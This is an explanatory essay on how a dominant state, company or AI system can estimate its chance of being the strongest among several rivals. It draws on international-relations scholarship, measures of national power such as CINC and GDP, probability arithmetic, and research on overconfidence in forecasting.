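# Planning among several rivals: when a dominant power can assume it is the strongest

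## What it means to be the top power

A state, a company or an artificial intelligence (AI) system that faces several rivals has to decide how far to plan on being the strongest. The problem is oldest and best documented for states. A government sets the size of its forces years before it uses them, promises to defend other countries and chooses which risks to run, all without a reliable ranking of states by strength. A government that overrates itself takes on commitments it cannot meet, while one that underrates itself pays for forces it does not need or gives way where it could have stood firm. The political scientist Jennifer Lind (2024) quotes the historian Edward Vose Gulick as saying that statesmen have to measure power, however primitive their scales.

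Measures of national power were crude in 1914, and Britain, Russia and the United States could each have claimed first place on at least one of them. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth (2023) recall that Britain could claim first place for its navy and its colonies, but that Germany had a bigger economy and a bigger army. Russia's army was bigger than Germany's, and the American economy was far larger than that of any of the other three.

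### Power, polarity and dominance

Political scientists use "power" to mean either the resources an actor has, such as money, people, weapons and technology, or its control over outcomes, including what it can get others to do. Brooks and Wohlforth think much talk of American decline confuses the two, as when people conclude from the failure to pacify Afghanistan or Iraq that the United States has lost its rank. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a paper from the Stimson Center in Washington, adds a practical reason for counting resources. Outcomes are visible only afterwards, so a measure based on them is little use in advance.

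A planner needs both senses, because it can count resources beforehand but wants outcomes. Usable power, the part of its resources that an actor is both able and willing to bring to a contest, connects the two. Emma Ashford argues in *An American Strategy for a Multipolar World* that Americans and their elected representatives no longer seem willing to pay for some long-standing parts of US foreign policy. If that is right, some American resources are not usable.

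A top power has more usable power than any single rival, though it may be weaker than its rivals combined. A dominant actor leads on the usual measures, such as economic output and military spending, but it may not be the top power. It has to decide whether to rely on that lead in its planning.

Polarity is the number of great powers, or poles, in a system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. The count depends on how a great power is defined, and Lind collects several conflicting definitions. For John Mearsheimer, a great power must be able to put up a serious fight in an all-out conventional war against the strongest state. Nuno Monteiro's stricter definition requires a great power to be able to sustain operations, unaided, in at least one important region beyond its own, at a level similar to the strongest state's. China meets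 Mearsheimer's definition much more easily than Monteiro's.

Some scholars use a rule, described by the Stimson Center, that classifies a system as unipolar if one state holds half of all power resources, bipolar if two states together hold half, and multipolar if it takes three or more. If a dominant actor has a strength of 100 and estimates each of its four rivals at 80, it is 25 percent stronger than each rival but holds only 24 percent of the total strength of 420. Adding one rival brings the share to 43 percent, and it takes a third actor to pass half, so the system is multipolar.

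Most scholars instead rely on their own judgment, and they reach different results. The Stimson Center compares three analyses of the 1919 system. One classifies it as unipolar, another as multipolar with power evenly spread, and the third as multipolar with a few states clearly ahead.

### Four claims in one

"We are the top power" usually bundles together four claims:

- We lead on the measure.
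- We would win the contests that matter.
- We would hold out against our rivals combined.
- Our lead will last as long as the plan.

Any one of them can be false while the other three are true.

An actor can trail on the chosen measure of power and still lead in the capabilities it needs. In *The Multipolar Mirage*, Lind (2025) puts China's gross domestic product (GDP) at 130 percent of the American figure, adjusted for what money buys in each country. The United States comes second on that measure but still has far more of the submarines, transport aircraft and bases that a distant war requires.

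The actor with the most resources may still lose the contests that matter, because contests happen in particular places. If an actor with 100 units of resources has to keep 40 at home or in other regions, it has only 60 to use against a rival that has 80 and is close to home. Even a huge local advantage may not achieve a political aim. In *The Unipolar Delusion*, Gvalia and Lebanidze (2026) describe the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. The two countries' forces degraded Iran's air defenses, struck its nuclear facilities and neutralized a significant part of its ballistic missile arsenal, but Iran still closed the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and mines. A memorandum of 15 June reopened the strait and started new nuclear talks, but did not settle the underlying rivalry. Gvalia and Lebanidze are arguing for restraint and choose their evidence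 accordingly, but the war is still a clear example because nobody doubted which side had more resources.

In the numerical example, the dominant actor has a strength of 100 and its rivals have a combined 320, or 160 if only two of them join forces. Holding out against them looks hopeless. The rivals do not need a formal alliance, because one can move while the dominant actor is busy with another. But strengths do not simply add up. Brooks and Wohlforth point out that China and Russia are each regional military powers, and that two regional powers do not make a global one. Holding out is also easier than winning. A country with oceans on both sides and a secure nuclear arsenal could plausibly defend its own territory against everyone and still lose a war near a rival's coast.

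Whether the lead will last matters because a shipbuilding program or a defense treaty can run for decades. If one of the rivals at 80 passes 100 in the eighth year of a fifteen-year plan, the plan rests on a false premise for almost half its life. Early in the twentieth century, Germany had little trouble quickly building a fleet that was technologically competitive with Britain's. Brooks and Wohlforth think modern weapons are too complex for anyone to do this as quickly today.

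The same four questions apply to AI companies and AI systems, though the measures and contests differ. A company can lead on test scores for its models but trail in customers, money or computing power, and its technical lead may be much shorter than the period its investment plan covers. An AI system can be an adviser, when a government or company asks it to estimate relative strength, or a rival itself. Being the top power requires much less than what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let its holder dominate all rivals even if they resisted together.

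### The dispute over American rank

Even for the United States, scholars disagree about the claim to lead on the measure, which seems the easiest of the four claims to check. Most accept that it is the strongest single state overall, but they disagree about how big its lead is and whether that lead puts it in a class of its own.

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the United States is still the top power, and their best evidence is military systems that are hard to copy. They count 13 kinds, from nuclear submarines to heavy transport planes, that give the United States control of the air, the open sea and space. China has less than a fifth of the American level in eight of them and more than a third in only two. They argue that closing those gaps would take decades. They also see far less balancing (other states arming or allying against the United States) than in earlier eras. They concede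 that the American lead has shrunk since the 1990s, and call the result "partial unipolarity." Their counts date from 2023, and China has kept building since.

C. Raja Mohan's *The Multipolar Delusion* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a strict definition of a pole. A pole must be able to project military force worldwide, lead in technology and industry, anchor alliances, shape norms, provide public goods and absorb shocks to the system. Mohan argues that only the United States can do all of this. He also points to how little resistance American pressure met in 2025. When Washington imposed tariffs on almost everyone, the European Union gave way, and Japan and South Korea agreed to invest $550 billion and $300 billion in the United States. Only China retaliated, and its restrictions on rare-earth exports led Washington to negotiate.

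The conclusion depends mostly on the definition, which is so demanding that the Soviet Union might not have met it. The tariff episode is evidence about outcomes, and the one country that fought back gained something by doing so. Mohan also wrote, eleven days before the war with Iran began, that no other power can stop the United States. Iran did not stop it, but did keep it from getting a decisive result.

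A published reply to Brooks and Wohlforth, available on the website of CISSM, a security studies center at the University of Maryland, disputes the idea that a pole must be nearly equal to the leader. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union all counted as poles, though each was far weaker than the strongest state of its day. They had enough power to influence the leader's calculations in peacetime and make a good showing in war, with adequate technology rather than the best. The reply also cites US conduct as evidence. American officials and experts routinely argue that the country can no longer meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and the government is seeking support from India, Japan and others against China, which a state with no peer would hardly need to do.

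Lind argues that bipolarity has replaced unipolarity, and the strongest reason is the Soviet precedent. The Soviet Union never had much more than 40 percent of American GDP, yet it preoccupied American security policy for more than three decades. China is much richer by comparison. It lags the Soviet Union only in military spending, which is 32 percent of the American level, whereas the Soviets matched that level. But China spends only about two percent of its GDP on its military, while the Soviets spent as much as 14 percent, so it could spend a good deal more without strain. Lind also derives a numerical threshold for great-power status from past cases and finds that only two countries exceed it today.

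Defenders of multipolarity point to the strength of countries below the top two. Lind's own figures support them: middle powers produced about 15 percent of world GDP in 1990 and about 30 percent in 2022, and their share of military spending also roughly doubled. The Stimson Center calls the emerging system "unbalanced multipolarity," with two states well ahead and many others strong enough to act independently. Brazil's finance minister described the country as too big to be choosing partners. In a conversation for Foreign Affairs (2025), Ashford favored the same label but also found the arguments for bipolarity very plausible. However, no third country comes close to the top two, which is why both Lind and Brooks and Wohlforth reject the term.

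This disagreement is only partly about words. Brooks and Wohlforth ask whether China can do worldwide what the United States does, while Lind asks whether China can compete as dangerously as the Soviet Union did. The answer to the first question can easily be no while the answer to the second is yes, and Lind's question is more relevant to a planner worried about a war over Taiwan. The label also matters because, as Drezner notes in *It Is a Bipolar World Whether Folks Like It or Not*, a government that acts as if the world were bipolar when it is multipolar may rely too heavily on countries that are not really allies.

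### How Washington ranks itself

In the *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025), the Trump administration ranks the country first in nearly everything it lists, including the economy, finance, technology and the armed forces. But it rejects global domination as a goal and describes the economic relationship with China as one between "near-peers." Mohan takes that phrase as a verdict on China's standing in general, although it comes from a passage about trade.

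In one passage on Asia, the White House aims to "restore" a favorable military balance. In another, it hopes to deter a war over Taiwan by "preserving" overmatch, meaning clear military superiority. The two may refer to different things, but a planner would want to know whether the United States still has that superiority. The White House also says that the American military "cannot, and should not have to, do this alone," referring to the defense of the island chain that runs from Japan to the Philippines.

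The Department of War's *2026 National Defense Strategy* followed on 23 January. Its covering memorandum says the United States has the most powerful military the world has ever seen. The department then says of the main rival, "By any measure, China is already the second most powerful country in the world," and adds that no state has been so powerful relative to the United States since the 19th century. The tone is neutral, and CSIS's *What Does the Trump Administration’s New National Defense Strategy Say About China?* points out that the 2018 and 2022 editions called China a strategic competitor, while this one does not.

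The department's phrase "by any measure" is wrong as it stands. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a defense research group, objects that the claim fails if nuclear weapons count as a measure, and the department itself writes that Russia has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Lind's figures add two exceptions. China ranks first, not second, on GDP adjusted for prices, and the Soviet Union's military spending was much closer to that of the United States than China's is now. China may well be second overall, but that depends on which measures matter, and the department does not explain how it decided this.

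The department is more guarded about rivals acting together, which it calls the "simultaneity problem." It wants the United States and its allies to prepare for opponents who strike in several regions at once, whether by agreement or because they see an opening. It says the alliance network is far wealthier than all potential adversaries combined and could produce more than enough forces if the allies invest properly, which by its own account most failed to do for decades. It does not claim that American forces could cope alone. A bipartisan commission warned in July 2024 that the country was unprepared for such a war, according to Axios's *Eight takeaways from the Pentagon's Donroe-inspired defense strategy* (2026).

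Both documents set goals for how long the lead should last, but neither forecasts how long it will. The White House wants the United States to remain the strongest country "for decades to come," and the Department of War wants peace through strength for just as long. A forecast would have to account for the department's observations that China's power is growing and that China can afford to spend more on its military than it does.

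## Measuring relative power and the chance of being first

Scholars measure national power in several ways, for different purposes. China ranks first on some of these measures, though the Department of War ranks it second. A planner who has chosen one measure still has only estimates of rivals' strength, and so can only assign a probability to being first. With several rivals, that probability is lower than most people would guess.

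### Five measures of national power

Statistical research on war has relied most on the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which grew out of work by the political scientist J. David Singer and colleagues in the 1960s. The current data set, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, covers the world's states from 1816 to 2022. Researchers take six quantities, work out a country's share of the world total for each, and average the six shares:

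CINC = (share of population + share of urban population + share of iron and steel production + share of energy consumption + share of military personnel + share of military spending) ÷ 6

A country with all of the world's people, steel, energy and soldiers would score 1. The United States in 1945 has the highest score on record, according to *cow_nmc*, a manual page for the statistics package peacesciencer.

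CINC uses the same formula to score Austria-Hungary in 1880 and Brazil in 2020, and researchers who study what makes wars more likely need that consistency. But half of the score comes from counts of people, city dwellers and soldiers, and nothing in the formula reflects technology, skill or organization. Lind lists some odd results. On CINC, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the 1970s, just as it was falling behind technologically. China was already close to the American level in the 1980s, and in 2007 India ranked third in the world, far ahead of France, Germany and Britain. A single data error can also distort a score, as when a typing error in the Correlates of War data put Russian military personnel in 2000 at about fifteen times the true number. Correcting it cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

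GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year, is simpler and more familiar. International organizations measure it regularly, and economic historians have estimated it for earlier centuries. At market exchange rates, GDP measures what a country could buy abroad, such as foreign technology or the goodwill of other governments. Adjusted for local prices (purchasing power parity), it measures what a country could buy at home, such as soldiers' labor and locally made ships. Most things cost less in China than in the United States, so the adjustment raises China's figure a lot.

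The main trouble with GDP as a measure of power is that a very large number of very poor people can produce a lot between them and have almost nothing left over for a navy. Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, makes this a general complaint about "gross" indicators, a term that covers both GDP and CINC. They count a country's assets and ignore its liabilities. A big population has to be fed, policed and cared for, and a big army may be tied down keeping order at home. Beckley wants to measure what remains after those costs. Nobody has accounts of that kind going back two centuries, so he uses a stand-in:

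Net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per capita

Multiplying GDP by GDP per capita gives GDP squared divided by population. If two countries have equal GDPs and one has four times as many people, the more populous one gets a quarter of the other's score.

That may be too harsh. Under the formula, anybody who produces less than half the national average lowers the country's score. For example, a country of ten people with a GDP of 100 has a GDP per capita of 10 and a score of 1,000. If the five poorest people, who produce 10 between them, leave, GDP falls to 90, but GDP per capita rises to 18 and the score to 1,620. It is hard to believe that the country has become 62 percent more powerful.

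Lind makes the related objection that GDP per capita, as an average, hides the most advanced parts of an economy. Soviet GDP per capita never exceeded 37 percent of the American level, yet in the early Cold War the Soviet Union led the world in chemistry, mathematics and physics and built first-rate nuclear and space technology, because its leaders held back consumer goods to pay for them. China today has hundreds of millions of people with low incomes and hundreds of millions with living standards comparable to those of developed countries. Lind rejects GDP per capita by itself as a measure of power but accepts Beckley's product. Because GDP per capita is one of the product's two factors, her objection applies there too, though with less force.

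Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, deal with the problem of poor, populous countries by subtraction. They take away from GDP what the population needs to stay alive and call the remainder surplus domestic product:

Surplus domestic product = GDP − (population × cost of subsistence per person)

Suppose that subsistence costs $1,000 per person a year and that two countries each have a GDP of $1 trillion. The country with 100 million people has a surplus of $900 billion, and the country with 800 million has $200 billion, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Beckley's product gives a ratio of 8 to 1. Subtracting subsistence seems the better method when some of the countries live near that level, as most did in the nineteenth century. It makes much less difference among today's leading powers, since China's GDP per capita is about $24,500 and subtracting $1,000 removes only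 4 percent. The formula also treats everything above subsistence as available to the state, although no government can tax all of it away.

Lind uses her own measure to estimate how strong a country has to be, relative to the leader, to count as a great power, rather than to determine who is ahead. She starts from a list of great powers between 1820 and 1990 on which historians and political scientists largely agree. For each decade she divides each great power's figure by that of the leading state, Britain in the nineteenth century and the United States after that. This gives 76 comparisons for the economic measures and 92 for the military ones. She calls the middle half of the results the normal range and treats its lower end as the threshold. For GDP the range runs from 17 to 45 percent of the leader's level, with a median of 27 percent.

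She also checks which measures separate the countries on the list from other countries. GDP, Beckley's product, military spending and the number of military personnel do this well. GDP per capita does not, because many small countries are rich. The economic measures need to be used with the military ones. In 1980, for example, Japan had 32 percent of the American level on Beckley's product, twice the level of a typical great power, but its military spending was 6 percent of the American level.

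The threshold is only as good as the list it is based on, which records expert opinion. It is also set at the 25th percentile, so a quarter of the historical cases on the list fall below it on any given measure. Falling below it is therefore fairly weak evidence that a country is not a great power. This matters most for Russia and India, which Lind puts close to the economic thresholds but far below the one for military spending. Lind adds that a great power would have defeated Ukraine, but the same reasoning from outcomes would have disqualified the United States in Vietnam.

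The threshold is most useful to planners for deciding which rivals to include in the calculation. Many countries with a quarter of the leader's GDP have been dangerous opponents, even though they look negligible in a ranking.

### The United States and China on each measure

The figures below come from Lind, with two exceptions. The figure for GDP at market exchange rates is older and comes from Eurasia Group's *Bipolarity is Back*. The figure for surplus domestic product is a rough calculation from Lind's numbers, assuming subsistence of $1,000 per person.

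| Measure | China as a percentage of the US level | In first place | Normal range for past great powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, adjusted for local prices (2023) | 130 | China | 17–45 |
| GDP, at market exchange rates (2020) | 71 | United States | – |
| Surplus domestic product (2023) | about 126 | China | – |
| GDP × GDP per capita (2023) | 36 | United States | 8–28 |
| Military spending (2023) | 32 | United States | 23–105 |
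| Military personnel (2023) | 153 | China | 88–267 |

China comes first on three of the six. It also leads on CINC, because the United States is ahead on only one of that index's six components, military spending.

The military spending figure probably makes China look weaker than it is. Beijing leaves some defense costs out of its published budget, and the coast guard, which is active in territorial disputes, belongs to an internal security force that is funded separately. China also pays its soldiers in its own currency at Chinese wages. Lind cites an estimate that adjusting for prices would add well over $100 billion to China's spending. This would narrow the gap, but the United States would still rank first.

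People can also agree on a measure and disagree about what the result means. Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per capita and concluded that China lags far behind the United States. Lind uses the same formula with newer data and puts China at 36 percent of the US level, but notes that the typical great power had only 15 percent and the Soviet Union 16 percent at its peak in 1970. Both can be right, since Beckley is ranking the two countries and Lind is asking whether China can compete.

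The best measure for a planner to use depends on the contest. For a short war far from home, past military spending is a reasonable guide, because it paid for the forces already in service. In a long war, industrial output at local prices matters more, because the two sides would have to replace ships and missiles for years. That measure favors China. It is safer to choose a measure before looking at the results, because an actor that wants to be first can usually find a measure by which it is first.

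### How well the measures predict results

A measure of power should help predict who will prevail. Beckley tested his measure, GDP multiplied by GDP per capita, on lists of past disputes and wars, and on long rivalries in which one country had more gross resources and the other had more net resources. For example, nineteenth-century China had far more people and a larger economy than Britain, but lost both Opium Wars. In these tests, Beckley's measure predicted the winner more often than GDP or CINC did. Rivalries in which the measures disagree are the most useful for comparing them, but there have been only a handful. The rich countries in those rivalries also tended to have better governments and more modern armies, so the apparent effect of wealth per person may be partly due to these other advantages.

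Researchers generally compare two countries' power using the capability ratio, which is one side's CINC score divided by the sum of both scores. In the numerical example, a dominant actor with a strength of 100 facing a single rival at 80 would have a ratio of 100 ÷ 180, or 0.56. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found such ratios barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcome of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war.

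They then gave the same data to machine-learning methods that could combine the components in any way that improved the predictions. The resulting score, called Dispute Outcome Expectations, predicted outcomes about ten times as well. So the raw numbers contain information about who will prevail, and averaging the six shares discards most of it. But the average was barely better than guessing, so even a tenfold improvement leaves many disputes unexplained. The score is also based on past disputes, which makes it a doubtful guide to a kind of contest that has not happened before.

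The failure may come partly from which disputes occur. Weak countries usually give way before a dispute starts, and those that stand firm often have some reason to think they can hold out, such as difficult terrain or a powerful friend. The disputes on record would then be the ones in which raw strength mattered least, and the capability ratio would be a better guide to power in general than to the outcome of a dispute already under way. This should not reassure a planner, because a rival that chooses to resist the strongest power will often have such a reason too.

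A side with far more resources than its opponent often fails to win. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2001), which a later book extended, studied wars between very unequal opponents. It counted a side as strong if it had roughly ten times its opponent's resources, after allowing for its commitments elsewhere. The French Ministry of Defence's reading note on the book, *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »* (2013), gives the results by half-century. The strong side won 88 percent of 34 wars between 1800 and 1849, 80 percent of 78 between 1850 and 1899, 65 percent of 43 between 1900 and 1949, and 49 percent of 43 between 1950 and 1999.

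Over the two centuries, the strong side won 141 of 198 wars, or about 71 percent. The figure for the last period is uncertain because it covers only 43 wars. If chance played any part in the outcomes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 64 percent. But the fall from 88 percent is too large to be due to chance in a small sample.

Arreguín-Toft explains the results by how the two sides fight. If both use the same general approach, such as sending regular armies against each other, the strong side's resources decide the outcome. If they use opposite approaches, as when a regular army faces guerrillas who refuse battle, the weak side can avoid the strong side's attacks and wait. Arreguín-Toft illustrates this with the 1974 boxing match in which Muhammad Ali let George Foreman tire himself out punching, then knocked him out in the eighth round. An older explanation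 is that the strong side cares less. A great power fighting a small war is not fighting for survival, so its public and politicians tire of the war first, and the bigger the gap in power, the less the war seems to matter to them. The boxing match is a counterexample, since Ali won even though both men wanted to win equally badly.

The two explanations are difficult to separate in real wars, because a guerrilla strategy works by outlasting the opponent's patience. Deciding who won is also difficult. Arreguín-Toft contrasts the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan after a decade of fighting with the American victory there in 2002 after a few months, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021.

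These wars were between great powers and far weaker opponents, many of them colonies or insurgents, so they don't show that a 25 percent lead is worthless, or gives worse than even odds, in a contest between rivals at 100 and 80. But the probability of winning has to be estimated separately, and the rest of the calculation concerns only the chance of being first.

### From estimates to a probability

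Suppose the dominant actor, at 100, estimates the strength of each of the four rivals at 80, with a standard deviation of 15. If the errors are normally distributed, it gives about a two-thirds chance that a rival's true strength is between 65 and 95, and a small chance that it is above 100. The arithmetic is the same whether the scale measures navies or the capabilities of AI systems.

Take one rival first. To be stronger than the dominant actor, it would have to exceed its estimate by 20 points, which is 20 ÷ 15 = 1.33 standard deviations. About 91 percent of a bell curve lies below that point:

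Chance of exceeding one rival = Φ((100 − 80) ÷ 15) = Φ(1.33) ≈ 0.909

Here Φ(z) stands for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its center.

To be first, the dominant actor has to exceed all four rivals at the same time. If the errors are independent, meaning that having underrated one rival makes it no more likely to have underrated another, the four chances multiply:

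Chance of being first = 0.909 × 0.909 × 0.909 × 0.909 ≈ 0.68

So an actor that faces four rivals, and is 91 percent sure of being stronger than any given one, has almost one chance in three of not being the strongest. A staff that assesses the rivals one at a time could easily miss this, because all four assessments would be reassuring.

The dominant actor's margin depends on the strongest rival, not the typical one. Each of the four rivals has an expected strength of 80, but one will probably turn out well above its estimate, so the expected strength of whichever is strongest is about 95. The dominant actor's expected margin is therefore about 5 points rather than 20, and it does not know in advance which rival will be the strongest.

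The chance falls with each additional rival of the same strength, to 83 percent with two, 75 percent with three, and a little under half with eight. Clearly weaker rivals hardly affect it. If three of the four stood at 50 instead of 80, the chance of being first would be back at about 91 percent. On most measures of power, the United States is closer to this second situation, because China is far ahead of whoever comes third. To be 90 percent sure of leading four rivals at 80, the dominant actor would need a strength of about 109.

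The general formula lets the estimates and the uncertainty differ from one rival to the next. If the actor's own strength is S, and it estimates rival 1 at m₁ with standard deviation s₁, and so on up to rival n, then with independent errors:

Chance of being first = Φ((S − m₁) ÷ s₁) × Φ((S − m₂) ÷ s₂) × … × Φ((S − mₙ) ÷ sₙ)

Every result depends on the standard deviations, and overconfident planners tend to make them too small.

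### Errors that the estimates share

Independence is a strong assumption because an actor usually estimates all of its rivals with the same methods, so a fault in those methods affects every estimate. For example, if a rich country compares military budgets at market exchange rates, and all four of its rivals have low wages and prices, it will underestimate all four by similar amounts.

In the extreme case the whole error is shared, so all four rivals are above or below their estimates by the same number of points. If the dominant actor exceeds one rival, it exceeds them all, so its chance of being first is its chance of exceeding a single rival, 91 percent. When the errors are only partly shared, the chance depends on how closely they move together, measured by a correlation that is 0 for independent errors and 1 for fully shared ones. At a correlation of 0.5 the chance of being first is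 about 76 percent, and at 0.8 it is about 82 percent.

A shared measurement error raises the probability that the dominant actor is first because it makes the failures occur together. With independent errors, the actor is not first in 32 percent of cases, but in most of those it is second. Exactly one rival is stronger in 27 percent of cases, and two or more are stronger in only 4 percent. With a fully shared error, the actor fails to be first in only 9 percent of cases, but then it is last, behind all four rivals. Which situation is worse depends on the plan. An actor that needs only to avoid being overwhelmed might prefer independent errors, despite the higher chance of not being first.

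An error that affects every actor equally does not change the ranking. If a measure overstates the strength of all five actors by a tenth, they stay in the same order. Errors can distort the ranking when they affect only the rivals' figures or only the dominant actor's. Such errors are probably common, because an actor has inside knowledge of its own forces but must estimate its rivals' forces from outside.

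### Uncertainty about one's own strength

The calculation so far has treated the figure of 100 as certain, but no actor knows its own strength that well. It knows how many ships it has but may not know how many would be ready for sea, how the crews would perform or how long the public would support a war.

Suppose that the dominant actor's own figure also has a standard deviation of 15, and that this error is independent of the errors about its rivals. The expected gap to each rival is still 20 points, but the standard deviation of the gap is now the square root of 15² + 15², or about 21.2, because the variances of independent errors add. The chance of exceeding one rival is then Φ(20 ÷ 21.2), or about 83 percent.

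The dominant actor's chance of being first is about 60 percent. This is higher than the 47 percent given by raising 0.83 to the fourth power, because the four comparisons are no longer independent. The actor's own strength enters into all of them, so if it has overrated itself, all four gaps shrink together. If its estimate of its own strength were somewhat more precise, with a standard deviation of 10, the chance would be about 63 percent.

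| What the dominant actor is unsure of | Chance of exceeding one rival | Chance of exceeding all four |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' strength, independent errors | 91% | 68% |
| Rivals' strength, errors correlated at 0.5 | 91% | 76% |
| Rivals' strength, errors fully shared | 91% | 91% |
| Rivals' strength and its own, independent errors | 83% | 60% |

All of these figures assume that the actor has chosen the right scale, and for the United States and China that assumption matters more than any other part of the calculation. On Beckley's scale, which multiplies GDP by GDP per capita, China scores 36 to the United States' 100, and with a standard deviation of 15 an American lead is practically certain. On GDP adjusted for local prices, China scores 130, and with the same standard deviation the United States has a 2 percent chance of being ahead. A planner who is 80 percent sure that Beckley's scale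 is right, and would otherwise trust price-adjusted GDP, should put the chance of an American lead at about 80 percent. Almost all of the remaining doubt is about which scale to use, so better intelligence on China's economy would do little to reduce it.

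## Correcting the estimate for overconfidence

The dominant actor's 68 percent chance of being first rests on a standard deviation of 15, which is only its own estimate of how wrong it could be. People tend to underestimate how wrong they could be. According to *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, by Soll, Palley and colleagues, ranges that people are 90 percent sure of contain the true value as little as half the time. The 68 percent estimate therefore probably needs correcting, but the size and even the direction of the correction depend on who made the estimate and how.

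### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The trouble with overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three errors that psychologists have called "overconfidence". Overestimation is thinking you are better than you are, overplacement is thinking you are better than others when you are not, and overprecision is being more certain than your evidence allows. A navy that expects to get 80 ships to sea and manages 60 has overestimated itself. If it also believes its fleet is larger than a rival's when it is smaller, it has overplaced itself. If it was nearly certain that the rival had 70 to 80 ships, and the rival has 95, it was overprecise.

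Overplacement is by definition a mistake about rank. Overestimation leads to it only if the actor overrates itself more than its rivals. In the numerical example, if the dominant actor's true strength is 95 instead of 100, its chance of being first falls from 68 to 50 percent. If it has also overrated all four rivals by five points, its chance stays at 68 percent. Overprecision can ruin the plan even when the actor ranks all five correctly, because an actor that thinks it is ahead will put too high a probability on being first.

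Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement often go in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own performance but think they did worse than others, and the reverse happens on easy tasks. They argue that people have limited information about how well they did, and even less about how others did, so they fall back on what they expected beforehand. Suppose everyone expects to score about 5 out of 10 on a test that turns out to be easy, and everyone gets 9. Someone with a rough sense of how it went might guess 8 for herself and 6 for the others, underrating herself while still believing she is above average. On a hard test where everyone gets 1, she might guess 2 for herself and 4 for the others.

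A government that has quickly defeated a weak opponent is in a similar position. It has seen its own forces succeed but hasn't seen its rivals try, so it may conclude that it is well ahead even if any of them could have done the same.

Overprecision is the most persistent of the three errors, according to Moore and Healy. It is also the easiest to measure, because a researcher can compare people's stated probabilities with how often they turn out to be right.

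### How well officials judge uncertainty

Jeffrey Friedman (2025) made that comparison in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, using a survey of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. The officials took the survey between 2015 and 2023, while attending one of four colleges that train senior officers. Each put probabilities on 30 to 40 statements, for a total of 63,130 judgments. Most of the statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined, and the others were forecasts.

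Statements that the officials considered 90 percent likely were true 57 or 58 percent of the time (the article gives both figures). Statements they considered 10 percent likely were true 32 percent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. All nineteen groups of officials were overconfident, as were soldiers and civilians, and Americans and non-Americans. Some officials answered in words instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68 percent of the time.

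Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower scores are better, and anyone who answers 50 percent to everything gets 0.25. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68 percent of them did worse than 0.25. The officials did know something, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often. But overconfidence worsened their scores by more than this knowledge improved them. If they had been less certain in every answer, 96 percent of them would have scored better.

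The officials also leaned toward believing whatever statement Friedman put to them. For example, some were asked for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and others for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more than ISIS. The two average answers should add up to 100 percent. Over 280 such pairs, they added up to 110 percent on average, and to more than 100 in 244 pairs. So a leader who asks "What are the chances that we are the strongest?" will probably get a higher figure than one who asks for the chance that some rival is stronger and subtracts the answer from 100. Friedman thinks the same bias may feed mutual optimism, in which two sides expect gains from fighting that add up to more than there is to win.

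A short warning about overconfidence made officials' estimates more accurate. Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 randomly selected officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. They scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not seen the warning, and almost all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. Their average was still worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50 percent every time. Nobody took the survey twice, so the experiment does not show whether the effect lasts.

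The survey tests quick intuition, as Friedman acknowledges. The officials answered dozens of questions in one sitting, without staff and with little at stake. The size of the error also depends on the questions, because more people will get a close comparison between two armed groups wrong than a question about well-known facts. Friedman argues that intuition should still be taken seriously because first impressions anchor later analysis and leaders often decide without much analysis. Senior members of the George W. Bush administration, for example, made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq.

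By contrast, intelligence forecasts that analysts write down and managers review have erred mainly toward underconfidence in one large study. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were most cautious about difficult questions and those that mattered most to policymakers, although people are usually more overconfident on harder questions.

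Mandel and Barnes suggest that the analysts were careful because they had to defend each forecast to skeptical managers and clients. Peers and other experts also commented on drafts. Experts in most academic studies, by contrast, know that researchers will pool their answers anonymously.

The Canadian score of 0.074 cannot be compared directly with the officials' 0.280, because the questions differed. The analysts wrote their own forecasts and may have preferred safe ones. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether they had come true, but including them with partial credit raised the score only to 0.090. In a follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers again found underconfidence across 2,013 forecasts, and no support for the idea that the topics were just easy.

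Review and accountability probably reduce overconfidence, but a planner should not assume that every reviewed estimate is too cautious. Friedman cites two smaller studies of American intelligence. In one, 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons were overconfident at first but improved over time. In the other, 99 forecasts were overconfident on some subjects and underconfident on others.

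### Rating oneself against rivals

The Canadian analysts were forecasting other countries' affairs and had no obvious reason to prefer one answer, whereas a government comparing itself with its rivals usually has such a reason.

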